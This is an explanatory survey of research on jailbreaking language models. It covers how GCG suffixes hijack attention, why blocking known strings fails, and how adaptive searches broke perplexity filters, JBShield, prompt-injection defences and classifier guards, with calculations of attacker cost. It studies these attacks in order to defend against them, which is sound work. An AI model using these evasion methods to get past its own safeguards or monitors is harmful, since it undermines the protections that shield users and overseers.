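One approach compares the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Suppose that in a toy model with two numbers per token, harmless requests average (1, 2) and harmful ones average (4, 2). The difference, (3, 0), gives a direction. A request's position along this direction indicates how strongly the model represents it as harmful, and researchers can shift the activations along it to change the model's behavior. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 paper by Andy Arditi and colleagues, argues that one such direction controls refusal. That paper and several others found that jailbreaks move the activations away from directions associated with harm.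 If one direction does control refusal, a vast number of different suffixes could work by shifting the activations the opposite way.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied how GCG suffixes cause such a shift. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They ran 300 searches, each for a different request, and added strings from intermediate steps to get 1,200 suffixes. The suffixes varied widely in strength. Most worked on more than 2 percent of 741 requests, and the best worked on up to 60 percent.

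A language model carries information from earlier tokens to later ones through a process called attention. The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked attention to the fixed markers between the user's message and the reply. Blocking the other routes stopped an attack only occasionally.

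This influence does more than make the model say "Sure". Even when the researchers wrote an agreeable opening into the reply themselves, so that the suffix didn't have to produce one, blocking attention to the markers defeated over 60 percent of the attacks for most suffixes.

They also tried the reverse on 300 requests, pairing a failed attack with a successful one and copying the attention output at the markers from the success into the failure. Most of the failed attacks then worked, although their text had not changed.

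To compare suffixes, the researchers calculated how much each one contributes to the last marker before the reply. The output of attention at that marker is a sum of contributions from all the earlier tokens, so they could measure how far the suffix's contribution points in the same direction as the total:

dominance = (suffix contribution · total) / (total · total)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix's dominance is then 12/16, or 0.75, and the request's is 0.25.

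GCG suffixes scored at least 1.5 times as high as other added text, such as random words, historical facts or instructions about style. In some layers of the model, the suffix accounted for almost all of the total, and the harmful request had almost no influence. The researchers call this hijacking. It offers a simple explanation for the earlier findings, because the model is less likely to treat a request as harmful when the request barely affects it.

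Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, was 0.55 across 350 suffixes on Gemma 2 and 0.62 across 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5. The relationship held even among attempts that ended in refusal, so it wasn't just a side effect of success. When Ben-Tov and colleagues changed GCG's loss to reward this kind of attention, the average suffix for Gemma 2 worked on 20.9 percent of requests, up from 11.2 percent.

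This is good evidence that GCG's suffixes share a mechanism, although correlations of this size leave much of the variation unexplained. It is weaker evidence about automated attacks in general, because all the suffixes came from one algorithm with one kind of target, and that alone could make them alike. The study did not test random search or the readable prompts of AutoDAN and PAIR.

The study's comparison with hand-written attacks is also limited. The researchers wrote short instructions telling the model to begin with "Sure", and these had clearly lower dominance than GCG suffixes. But when GCG started from these instructions, its search began at a higher dominance and usually produced suffixes that worked on more requests. The hand-written instructions and GCG suffixes may therefore differ only in degree. The study didn't measure long role-play prompts such as DAN, which could work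 quite differently.

The model R2D2 was trained to resist GCG, but the readable prompts of PAIR and TAP still worked on it far more often than GCG did. This suggests that jailbreaks don't all rely on the same weakness.

### What a shared mechanism would offer a defender

A defender who knows how a family of attacks works inside the model can defend against it without listing the strings. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested such a defense by finding the strongest 1 percent of attention contributions from the user's message to the markers and reducing each to a tenth of its size. The method needs no retraining and works without identifying which part of a message is the suffix. On 1,500 GCG attacks for each of three models, it cut the success rate from 60 percent to between 9 and 24 percent. The models' scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most about 2 percentage points.

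Circuit breakers, which also act on a model's internal processing, were effective against many different suffixes. When Kumar and colleagues added them to Llama-2 and tried 200 AmpleGCG-Plus suffixes on each of 520 requests, the attack succeeded on only 10 requests.

Both tests used suffixes developed against unprotected models. Ben-Tov and colleagues made GCG's suffixes stronger by adding a reward for hijacking to the loss. An attacker could just as easily add a penalty for hijacking and search for suffixes that work another way.

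## Why does blocking known attacks fail against a search algorithm?

Zou and colleagues warned Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the same week that they published their attack (Metz, 2023). Fast Company Middle East reports that the companies had time to block the exact strings in the paper, but Kolter then gave WIRED new strings that his team had found for ChatGPT and Google's Bard. "We have thousands of these," he said. TechRadar's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT could be security nightmares* confirms that the string WIRED printed no longer worked on ChatGPT.

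Blocking a string stops only that exact text, not the thousands of variations that Liao and Sun found. A longer blocklist would hardly help, because none of AmpleGCG's suffixes matched any that GCG had produced for the same requests.

A developer can also retrain the model to refuse when it sees the string. Kolter said at his 2023 talk that an attacker with the model's weights can then search again and "find a different one". He expected a closed model to be harder to attack, since the attacker has no copy of the retrained version to run the search on. An attacker might train an imitation of it, but he said it remained to be seen whether that would work.

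### What a patch costs the attacker

Suppose a patch stops a fraction f of the attacks that independent runs of a search produce. Let n be the average number of runs an attacker needs to get one attack past it. The attacker always has to make one run. With probability f, the patch stops the result and the attacker is back at the beginning, with n more runs to go on average. Therefore

n = 1 + f × n, which gives n = 1/(1 − f)

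| Share of new attacks stopped | Average runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |

A patch that stops 99 percent of new attacks makes the attacker do 100 times as much work. Whether that is enough depends on how much computing each run takes. In the "purple" experiment described earlier, finding one suffix took an average of 12 hours on a single graphics processor. A hundred such runs would take 50 days on one processor, or 12 hours on a hundred of them. That is a serious obstacle for a casual attacker but not for a well-funded group, which would need to succeed only once if the result were a universal suffix.

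In this formula, f is the share of new attacks that the patch stops. A patch normally stops all the examples used to build it, so its success on them reveals almost nothing about f. Anthropic's figure of more than 99 percent for the classifier it added to Claude Fable 5 applies to the technique that Amazon had reported. If the figure also held for new attacks, it would mean at least 100 times the work.

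The formula also assumes that the attacker keeps running the same search until a result happens to get past the patch. If all the search's results share a feature that the patch detects, f could be 1, and no number of runs would help. But the attacker can then change the search. If the score takes account of the patch, the search can move towards inputs that get past it, so the number of runs needed may be far below 1/(1 − f).

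### Filters for unreadable text

GCG's suffixes do have an obvious feature in common, which is that they look like gibberish. In the month or so after GCG appeared, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that measures this. It uses perplexity, a number that is high when a language model finds a text improbable. The filter calculates the logarithm of the perplexity, which is the average loss per token,

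log perplexity = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | earlier tokens)

where n is now the number of tokens, and blocks any prompt above a chosen limit.

Suppose the model gives each token of a 20-token pancake request a probability of 0.2 and each token of a 20-token suffix a probability of 0.0001. The request alone scores 1.61, the suffix alone 9.21 and the two together 5.41. A limit of 5 would block the attack and let the request alone through. But with a suffix of only five tokens, the whole prompt would score 3.13 and pass, because the request brings down the average. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a filter that checks the text in short windows. A ten-token window containing the five suffix tokens and five request tokens would score 5.41 and be blocked.

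The filters' limit was the highest perplexity of any plain request in a standard collection of harmful requests. On five open models, the filter that checks whole prompts caught at least 99 percent of GCG's attacks and the filter that checks windows of text caught all of them, so f was practically 1 by this test.

Then they let the attack adapt by adding perplexity to GCG's loss:

loss = (1 − α) × loss on the target + α × loss on readability

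The setting α controls how much weight the search gives to readable text. With α at 0.1, nearly all the suffixes got past the simpler filter, but only about a fifth got past the windowed filter, and the suffixes became much less effective. At higher values of α, the attack did worse than sending the harmful request with no suffix.

Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten raised the success rate from 32 to 52 percent, and the share of suffixes that passed the filter with ten-token windows from 17 to 32 percent. If working suffixes were as likely to pass as the others, about 17 percent of the attacks would have both worked and passed the filter. The search could therefore get around the filter, but about two-thirds of the working suffixes would still have been blocked. Jain and colleagues had expected an optimiser to get through easily, as it does with images. They concluded that the text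 optimisers of 2023 were not very good, but left open whether better ones would come.

Attackers don't need a better version of GCG to evade a filter for gibberish, because other search algorithms, such as AutoDAN and PAIR, produce readable text. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) lists both among several methods that can get past perplexity filters. These filters are still useful against GCG.

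The filter also flags some harmless prompts. In Jain and colleagues' tests on ordinary instructions, the simpler version wrongly flagged an average of 6 percent and the version with windows 9 percent. They considered these rates too high to reject every flagged prompt outright, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence instead. Companies seem to care about these false alarms. Kolter said his team's attacks stopped working on ChatGPT for a time in autumn 2023, when it would begin to answer, then break off and decline. He guessed, but couldn't confirm, that OpenAI had added a moderation model and later removed it because it interfered with normal use.

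### Training on collected attacks

Developers can also add attacks to the examples that teach a model to refuse. This ought to generalise better than a filter, since models already learn from a few examples to refuse harmful requests in general. But the new examples still come from attacks that somebody has already found.

Jain and colleagues wanted to train on GCG's suffixes, but making a single one could take hours. Instead, they gave LLaMA-7B, an early open model, extra training in which a fifth of the examples were harmful prompts written by people and paired with refusals. GCG succeeded on 96 percent of requests before this training and on 95 or 96 percent afterwards, depending on the version.

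That result is weaker evidence than it seems. Before the training, the model complied with 95 percent of harmful requests without an attack, and afterward it still complied with 89 to 94 percent. It had barely learned to refuse plain requests, so there was little reason to expect it to resist GCG. When the researchers also trained the model away from harmful answers, it began repeating words such as "cannot" in reply to nearly everything.

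Nasr and colleagues point out that training image models on a fixed set of stored attacks also failed. The training methods that did help, such as Mądry and colleagues', searched for new attacks against the current version of the model at every step, so the attacks changed as the model did. Even then, they protected only against the kind of attack used in training. Doing the same for text takes far more computation, because an attack on an image may need fewer than ten gradient steps, while GCG needs thousands of runs of the model.

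### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Most published defences have looked much stronger than LLaMA-7B did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues argue that this is because researchers usually test them against a fixed collection of old attacks, or against a standard algorithm such as GCG that is not adapted to the defence. They adapted attacks to each of 12 recent defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. For most of the 12, the attack success rate rose above 90 percent.

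Only two of the 12 are defences against jailbreaks, and the others try to stop prompt injection. The defences fall into four groups:

| Group | Defences tested |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| A check the attacker supposedly can't foresee | Data Sentinel, MELON |

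Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. They used an evolutionary search against eight of the 12 defences and a specially trained attacker model against the other four. They also used a gradient attack against one of those four. All the automated attacks ran the same basic loop, in which a program proposed an input, scored the result and used the best attempts to make new ones.

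The main attack on the two jailbreak defences used reinforcement learning to train an attacker language model. For each harmful request, the attacker had 32 separate sessions with five attempts in each. It was given the section of the defence's paper that explained how the defence worked. Its score depended partly on the probability the target model assigned to a harmful answer, so the attack needed more access than ordinary chatbot users have.

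This attack succeeded on 98 percent of requests against RPO, which adds an instruction that its developers had optimised against earlier attacks. It succeeded on 100 percent against Circuit Breakers, which had blocked AmpleGCG-Plus on nearly every request in the test described in the previous section. The two tests differ in other ways too, but AmpleGCG-Plus was trained on attacks against unprotected models, while Nasr and colleagues optimised their attack against the defended model itself.

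The attacks often did poorly at first. Against Data Sentinel, a defence against prompt injection, the attacker's early attempts all failed. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked and quickly improved them until they got past the defence. A test that stopped after the first rounds would have made Data Sentinel look secure.

For most of the prompt injection defences, Nasr and colleagues used an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts. It could send up to 800 queries for each of 80 test cases. When the defence was a filter, the search also received the filter's verdict and confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model under attack. The "Queries" column gives the median number of queries the search needed to find its first success, leaving out the cases where it failed:

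| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

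PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, so by the 1/(1 − f) formula an attacker who kept sending that attack would never succeed. The adaptive search succeeded in 71 percent of cases, and its successes typically took 46 queries instead of 13, about three and a half times as many. PIGuard was still the strongest of these defences, with the search succeeding in 49 to 71 percent of cases across the four models tested, but it also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

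Knowing how a defence worked helped the attacker, but the search could also succeed without this knowledge. Against MELON on the open model Llama-3.3-70B, it succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker had no information about the defence, and 95 percent when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

The results for GPT-5 Mini are less one-sided. With no defence, the fixed attack never worked on this model, while the search succeeded 75 percent of the time. The undefended model would therefore have scored perfectly on the fixed test. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate to 47 percent, and PIGuard cut it to 49 percent. Nasr and colleagues say that defences based on prompting offer no improvement over an undefended model, which fits the Gemini results much better than the GPT-5 Mini results.

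Some of the remaining protection may come from bad luck in the search. Nasr and colleagues ran it once per case, without restarts, and found that results varied a lot between runs. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. They expected several independent runs to do significantly better, for the same reason that random restarts help attacks on image models.

The experiment shows that a determined attacker with plenty of computing power can get past these defences. It wasn't designed to measure how much effort a typical attacker would need to break each one, and Nasr and colleagues warn against using the numbers to rank the defences because the tests differed. They still think filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks. Human attackers in a separate contest also broke all the defences it covered.

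### JBShield, tested again in 2026

The defences above mostly work on text or on the model's training. A defence that uses the model's activations might generalise better, because thousands of different suffixes can have the same effect on them. JBShield, for example, compares a prompt's activations with two directions, one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and one that separates requests with a known jailbreak from the same requests without it. It flags a prompt that scores high on both.

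JBShield's developers reported that no GCG attack succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B, even when they changed the attack to target the defence. In *Revisiting JBShield*, a preprint from May 2026, Derya and Sunar note that the original paper gives few details of that adapted attack and that they could find no public code for it. They built their own, with full access to the model and the defence and a budget of 600 GCG steps per request.

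Ordinary GCG also failed in Derya and Sunar's tests. A version that tried to suppress the model's refusal without considering the detector did little better, and only six of its 98 suffixes both worked and escaped detection. When they made JBShield part of the score, the search succeeded on 47 of 100 requests in the best setting. They report this as 53.4 percent because they exclude 12 requests for which the search produced no candidate. The average over five settings was 46.2 percent.

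JBShield also has a second part, which changes the model's activations when it detects signs of an attack. With this part included, the attack's success rate reached at most 30.7 percent, much lower than against the detector alone but far above the reported zero. Rebuilding JBShield with up to 50 examples instead of 10 didn't stop the attack.

Derya and Sunar propose a replacement that learns what ordinary prompts, both harmful and harmless, look like inside the model and flags anything unusual. It needs no examples of jailbreaks, so it isn't limited to catching attacks that resemble those already collected. Their best adaptive attack against it succeeded only 7 percent of the time and took 13 times as much computing. The result is promising, but JBShield's developers had also tested their own defence and found no attack that worked.

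### Learning more from each attack

Peng and colleagues assume that no defence will stop every attack. They propose that companies watch for new jailbreaks and quickly respond to each with a patch broad enough to cover similar attacks. Their main idea is to have a language model turn one observed attack into many examples.

Suppose the company discovers a jailbreak that asks for a pancake recipe as part of a play. A language model describes the strategy, then writes similar prompts for other forbidden requests. One might ask for a waffle recipe in a different play, and another for a toast recipe in an opera. Peng and colleagues tried 1,000 times to generate such examples for each type of attack and used the results to train Llama Guard 2, a separate model that checks prompts before the chatbot sees them.

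They tested this on six types of attack, including PAIR, Crescendo, requests in cipher and prompts full of examples of bad behaviour. The guard protected three models: GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The defender saw one successful example of each type of attack. They then tested the new guard on other attacks of the same type and on variants it had not seen. For the cipher attack, for instance, the known examples used a letter-shifting cipher or numeric codes, while the unseen variant used Morse code.

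Training the guard on the expanded examples cut the success rate of known attack types by 99.6 percent and that of the unseen variants by 93.6 percent. By the formula, an attacker who kept using a known type would need at least 240 times as many attempts as before. One who switched to the variants would need about 15 times as many, or around 300 attempts for an attack that used to take 20.

Most of the benefit came from the additional examples. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard only on the original attacks, repeated many times, attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time on average over both kinds of test. With 1,000 attempts to generate new examples, that rate fell to about 1.3 percent. Using a more capable model to write the examples helped less. The success rate was about 40 percent lower with the strongest model tested than with the weakest.

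The type of patch also mattered. Peng and colleagues had a language model write text-matching rules from the same examples. These rules cut the success rate of known types of attack more than 15-fold, but worked much less well on the unseen variants. Similarly, random typos could partly defeat ChatGPT's 2023 safeguard. The retrained guard generalised much better and refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The increase may have been small partly because they trained the guard on harmless prompts from the same collection they used for the test.

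These results are the best evidence that patching known attacks helps. A good patch can stop many attacks its developers have never seen, including those generated by automated methods such as PAIR. But the variants were fixed in advance, so the 93.6 percent figure applies to an attacker who makes one change without checking whether it works. Peng and colleagues did not run a new search against the updated guard. They acknowledge that attackers who know about the system might find ways to exploit it, and they call for more research on this.

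Such a search might work, because the six types of attack didn't include GCG and the guard is itself a language model that a search can target. Kolter described running GCG on the original Llama Guard on the day Meta released it in 2023. His team found strings that made it label a dangerous request as safe, and the same strings worked on anything else they tried. The search was easy because Meta had published the weights. A retrained guard would be harder to attack this way if the company kept it private.

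Rapid response also depends on noticing a jailbreak in time. Peng and colleagues assume that the company can identify harmful answers after sending them, even if it can't check them beforehand. That may be good enough when an attacker needs a long series of answers to do any damage. They write that rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer could cause serious harm.

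## Which defences make automated search harder?

Developers can defend a model without relying on examples of past attacks. They can run an attack during training, garble each prompt before the model reads it, check conversations against written rules, or withhold the feedback that a search depends on. Attackers have found ways around all four, but some of these defences make an attack much slower or more expensive.

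### Running the attack during training

Training on stored attacks leaves a model open to new ones. Adversarial training instead runs a new search against the current model at every step, as Mądry and colleagues did with image classifiers. For jailbreaks, the developer looks for the weights that minimise

the average over requests of [the maximum over suffixes of p(target opening | request + suffix)]

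The attacker's search tries to find the maximum inside the brackets, while training tries to lower the average of those maximums. This is why researchers call it a min-max objective. Suppose only two suffixes, A and B, can get the toy model to explain pancakes:

| Version of the model | Target's probability with A | Target's probability with B | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
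| After training on a stored copy of A | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After a new search finds B and training continues | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

After the first round of training, the model looks safe to anyone who tests only A. The new search finds B, so the developer can train against B too.

For real models, nobody can compute the true maximum because there are too many suffixes to check, so training has to use the best suffix that a fairly short search can find.

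Even a short search takes a lot of compute. *HarmBench* (2024) describes how the developers of R2D2, the open model trained to resist GCG, reduced the amount needed. They kept a collection of 180 attacks in progress instead of starting every search from scratch. At each of 500 training steps, they ran five GCG steps on each of eight attacks from the collection, and every 50 training steps they refreshed a fifth of it. This comes to 500 × 8 × 5 = 20,000 GCG steps, compared with two million if they had run eight complete 500-step searches at every training step.

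GCG succeeded much less often on R2D2 than on the Llama-2 models, but those models differ from R2D2 in many ways besides its adversarial training. Zephyr 7B, a similar model without that training, is a better comparison. R2D2 resisted every attack better than Zephyr did, but the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP.

Later attacks exploited that gap. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a 100 percent success rate on R2D2 with a hand-written prompt and random search. *HarmBench* suggests training against several different attacks at once. This might help, but each added attack makes training more expensive, and an attacker can still look for one the developers left out.

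### Altering the prompt and taking a vote

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that changing a small percentage of the characters in a GCG suffix often cuts its success rate by a factor of more than ten. This is probably because the search chose particular tokens, and a single changed character can turn one token into several different ones.

*SmoothLLM* (2023) describes a defence built on this weakness. The system makes N copies of each prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and sends all the copies to the model. A judge then decides which replies are jailbroken. If more than a set fraction are, usually half, the system returns one of those replies at random. Otherwise, it returns one of the others.

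Suppose a suffix still works on 20 percent of altered copies, and the system makes five. The attack needs at least three of the five to work:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The vote therefore cuts the attack's chance of success from 20 percent to about 6 percent. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Chance that the attack works on one altered copy | Success with 5 copies | Success with 11 copies |
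|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% |

As the last row shows, the vote makes a jailbreak more reliable if it survives typos most of the time, as a readable role-play may well do. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) says that random character changes work well against GCG but give only moderate protection against PAIR. They also make the model worse at ordinary tasks, since harmless questions get typos too. The paper instead proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

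Best-of-N attacks models with the same kind of random typos that SmoothLLM uses to defend them. Best-of-N needs only one altered copy to work, whereas an attack on SmoothLLM needs most of the copies to work at once. But an attacker can send the same prompt to SmoothLLM repeatedly, and the system makes new random changes each time. If each attempt has a 5.8 percent chance of success, at least one of 40 attempts would succeed about 91 percent of the time.

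An attacker could also search for a suffix that withstands typos by scoring each candidate on several altered copies. With ten copies per candidate, a full GCG search would take 2.56 million evaluations instead of 256,000. That is a real obstacle, but the defender also has to run extra copies of every prompt, including harmless ones. With five copies, each answer takes about five times as much computing.

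### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check for forbidden content, however the attacker asks for it. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow a model to explain high-school chemistry but not to help anyone obtain restricted chemicals.

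A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category on the list. The developers then have these examples translated, reworded and combined with known jailbreak techniques, and train the classifiers on the results. The rules, rather than past attacks, determine what counts as harmful. If a new danger appears, the developers can add a rule and generate new examples.

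One defence uses two classifiers that are separate from the chatbot. The first checks the user's prompt. The second checks the answer as the chatbot writes it, estimating after every token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate gets too high. GCG usually searches for a suffix that makes the chatbot begin with "Sure, here is". That target is much less useful against this defence, because the rest of the answer still has to get past the second classifier.

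Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,720 hours trying (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with about the same detail. One report looked like a complete success at first, but it depended on an error in how Anthropic had set up the system.

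This early version also refused many more harmless requests than later ones. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, which increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. In automated tests, it refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts not seen in training, compared with 14 percent for the chatbot alone. The two most impressive results, the thousands of hours of human testing and the small increase in refusals, come from different systems.

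*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found ways around the original design. Some of these attacks also made the chatbot much less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent, and another reduced it to 49 percent. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore still receive a poor answer, although the gap between the two scores suggests that better attacks could reduce the model's capability less.

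The new design has an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. Running a large classifier over every conversation takes a lot of compute, so the final version starts with a linear probe, a check that needs much less. The probe takes the activations that the chatbot has already computed, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. On an open model with 27 billion weights, this takes about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

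The probe sends only suspicious conversations to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of conversations to the larger classifier. The combination was also harder to fool than the larger classifier alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by having people attack them. They counted a breach when one attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

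| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Breaches | Queries sent by testers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the original design still added 23.7 percent to the cost of running a chatbot, the final one would add less than 1 percent. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the original had a rate of only 0.073 percent.

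The final design is probably more secure than the original, but one breach is too few to establish by how much. Testers found that breach after 30 hours, in a test that ran to about 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries, and no attack got answers to all eight questions. The original design had 13 breaches in 695,000 queries, a rate that would produce only 3.7 in 198,000. If breaches occurred at random at that rate, testers would find one or none about 12 percent of the time.

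People working for a bounty did most of the testing. Outside the bounty programme, experts found universal jailbreaks for the version with two separate classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Withholding the feedback

A search can improve an attack only if it can measure which changes help. In the earlier example, random search kept a change that raised the probability of "Sure" from 0.010 to 0.012. An attacker who can see exact probabilities can detect this increase with one query, but one who sees only the replies has to count how often they begin with "Sure". That attacker would need about 22,000 replies to each version of the prompt for the difference to be twice its standard error.

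Providers can therefore make random search much harder by hiding probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues mention two earlier attacks that relied on a setting in OpenAI's API that let an attacker influence the reported probabilities. Neither attack was effective after OpenAI changed how the setting worked.

But hiding the probabilities doesn't stop an attacker from reusing suffixes found on another model, or from using Best-of-N or PAIR.

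Best-of-N and PAIR still need repeated attempts, which a provider can limit or use as a warning sign. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, sets off an alarm with probability d, and otherwise simply fails. If the provider closes an account after one alarm, the attacker's chance s of succeeding before that happens is

s = q + (1 − q − d) × s, which gives s = q/(q + d)

If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding and a 5 percent chance of getting the account closed, each account has about a 2 percent chance of succeeding before closure, so the attacker would need 51 accounts on average. Without closures, 3,000 attempts from a single account would have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success.

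A provider can't be this strict because of false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05 percent of harmless queries at random, 39 percent of harmless users will set off at least one alarm within 1,000 queries. Waiting for ten alarms would protect nearly all of them, but it would raise the attacker's chance per account to about 18 percent. The benefit then depends on how hard it is to open new accounts and whether the provider can link accounts opened by the same person.

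OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a less drastic approach, in which GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts OpenAI considers high-risk, and monitoring systems cover more of those users' activity. OpenAI has also used automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks and improve its defences against them. On the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this gain to new training techniques, so it doesn't show how much the account restrictions help.

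### Models that anyone can download

None of these restrictions apply once an attacker has the weights. The attacker can compute exact probabilities and gradients and try as many prompts as their hardware allows, all without an account.

Classifiers and voting systems run alongside a model, so anyone with a copy can leave them out. Adversarial training changes the weights, so its effects remain in every copy. But according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), people can cheaply remove a model's trained tendency to refuse. They then don't need a jailbreak. The developer also can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

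UK AISI sees some early promise in removing harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns it. It is still unclear how well this works in practice and how much useful knowledge the model would also lose.

### How long expert attackers have needed

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but some have taken much longer than others. It compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed only 10 minutes to find and apply a known method for getting answers about biological misuse from the first system. Experts spent over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, developing a new method for the second.

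In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the head of the institute's red team says that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological requests, one of the most heavily defended subjects, but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. UK AISI found that differences in general ability explained less than 10 percent of the variation in robustness across models in a public attack competition. It concluded that the effort a company had put into its defences mattered most. Companies still differ widely. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests that put the cost of a universal jailbreak at about $58 for one leading model and over $14,200 for two others.

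The most recent time available is from 2026, when the red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The earlier seven-hour result concerned biology, so the shorter time doesn't show that progress has stopped. If requests outside biology used to take around 10 minutes, six hours may be a large improvement.

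The institute also recorded its times under conditions that ordinary attackers don't have. OpenAI gave the institute's testers access to unreleased safeguards and to the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some enforcement during the tests. In one demonstration described by The Indian Express, four of the institute's experts used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts before it gave instructions for making a biological weapon. A provider that limits queries or closes suspicious accounts might have interrupted an outsider who tried this. The institute also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack.

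In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In November, it warned that the choice of attacks in an evaluation can make a monitor seem more reliable than it is.

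## How far does one attack carry across requests and models?

How widely a jailbreak can be used depends on how many requests it works for, how many models it works on, and what access and skill its user needs. These can vary separately. One text might get the toy model to explain every kind of breakfast but fail on all other models, while another might get only a pancake recipe, but from ten models. Some texts work for anyone who pastes them in, while others need an expert to steer the conversation.

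### GCG's results on closed models

Zou and colleagues developed three short suffixes on open models and tried them on closed ones with 388 requests. The last column gives the most successful short suffix for each model:

| Model | Request alone | Request plus "Start with 'Sure, here's'" | Best short suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 34.5% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 0% | 37.6% |
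| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 0% | 36.1% |

The suffix found by searching on both Vicuna and Guanaco models did best on every model except GPT-4, where it succeeded 29.1 percent of the time. It worked on between 29 and 47 percent of requests with four of the five models, which is impressive for a string that nobody had adjusted to any of them. On all five, however, it failed more often than it worked.

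The PaLM-2 figure of 36.1 percent is higher than the success rate for a single reply because it allows eight replies per request. If every request were equally hard, the rate for one reply would be 5.4 percent. Some requests are easier than others, so the true rate for one reply lies somewhere between those two numbers.

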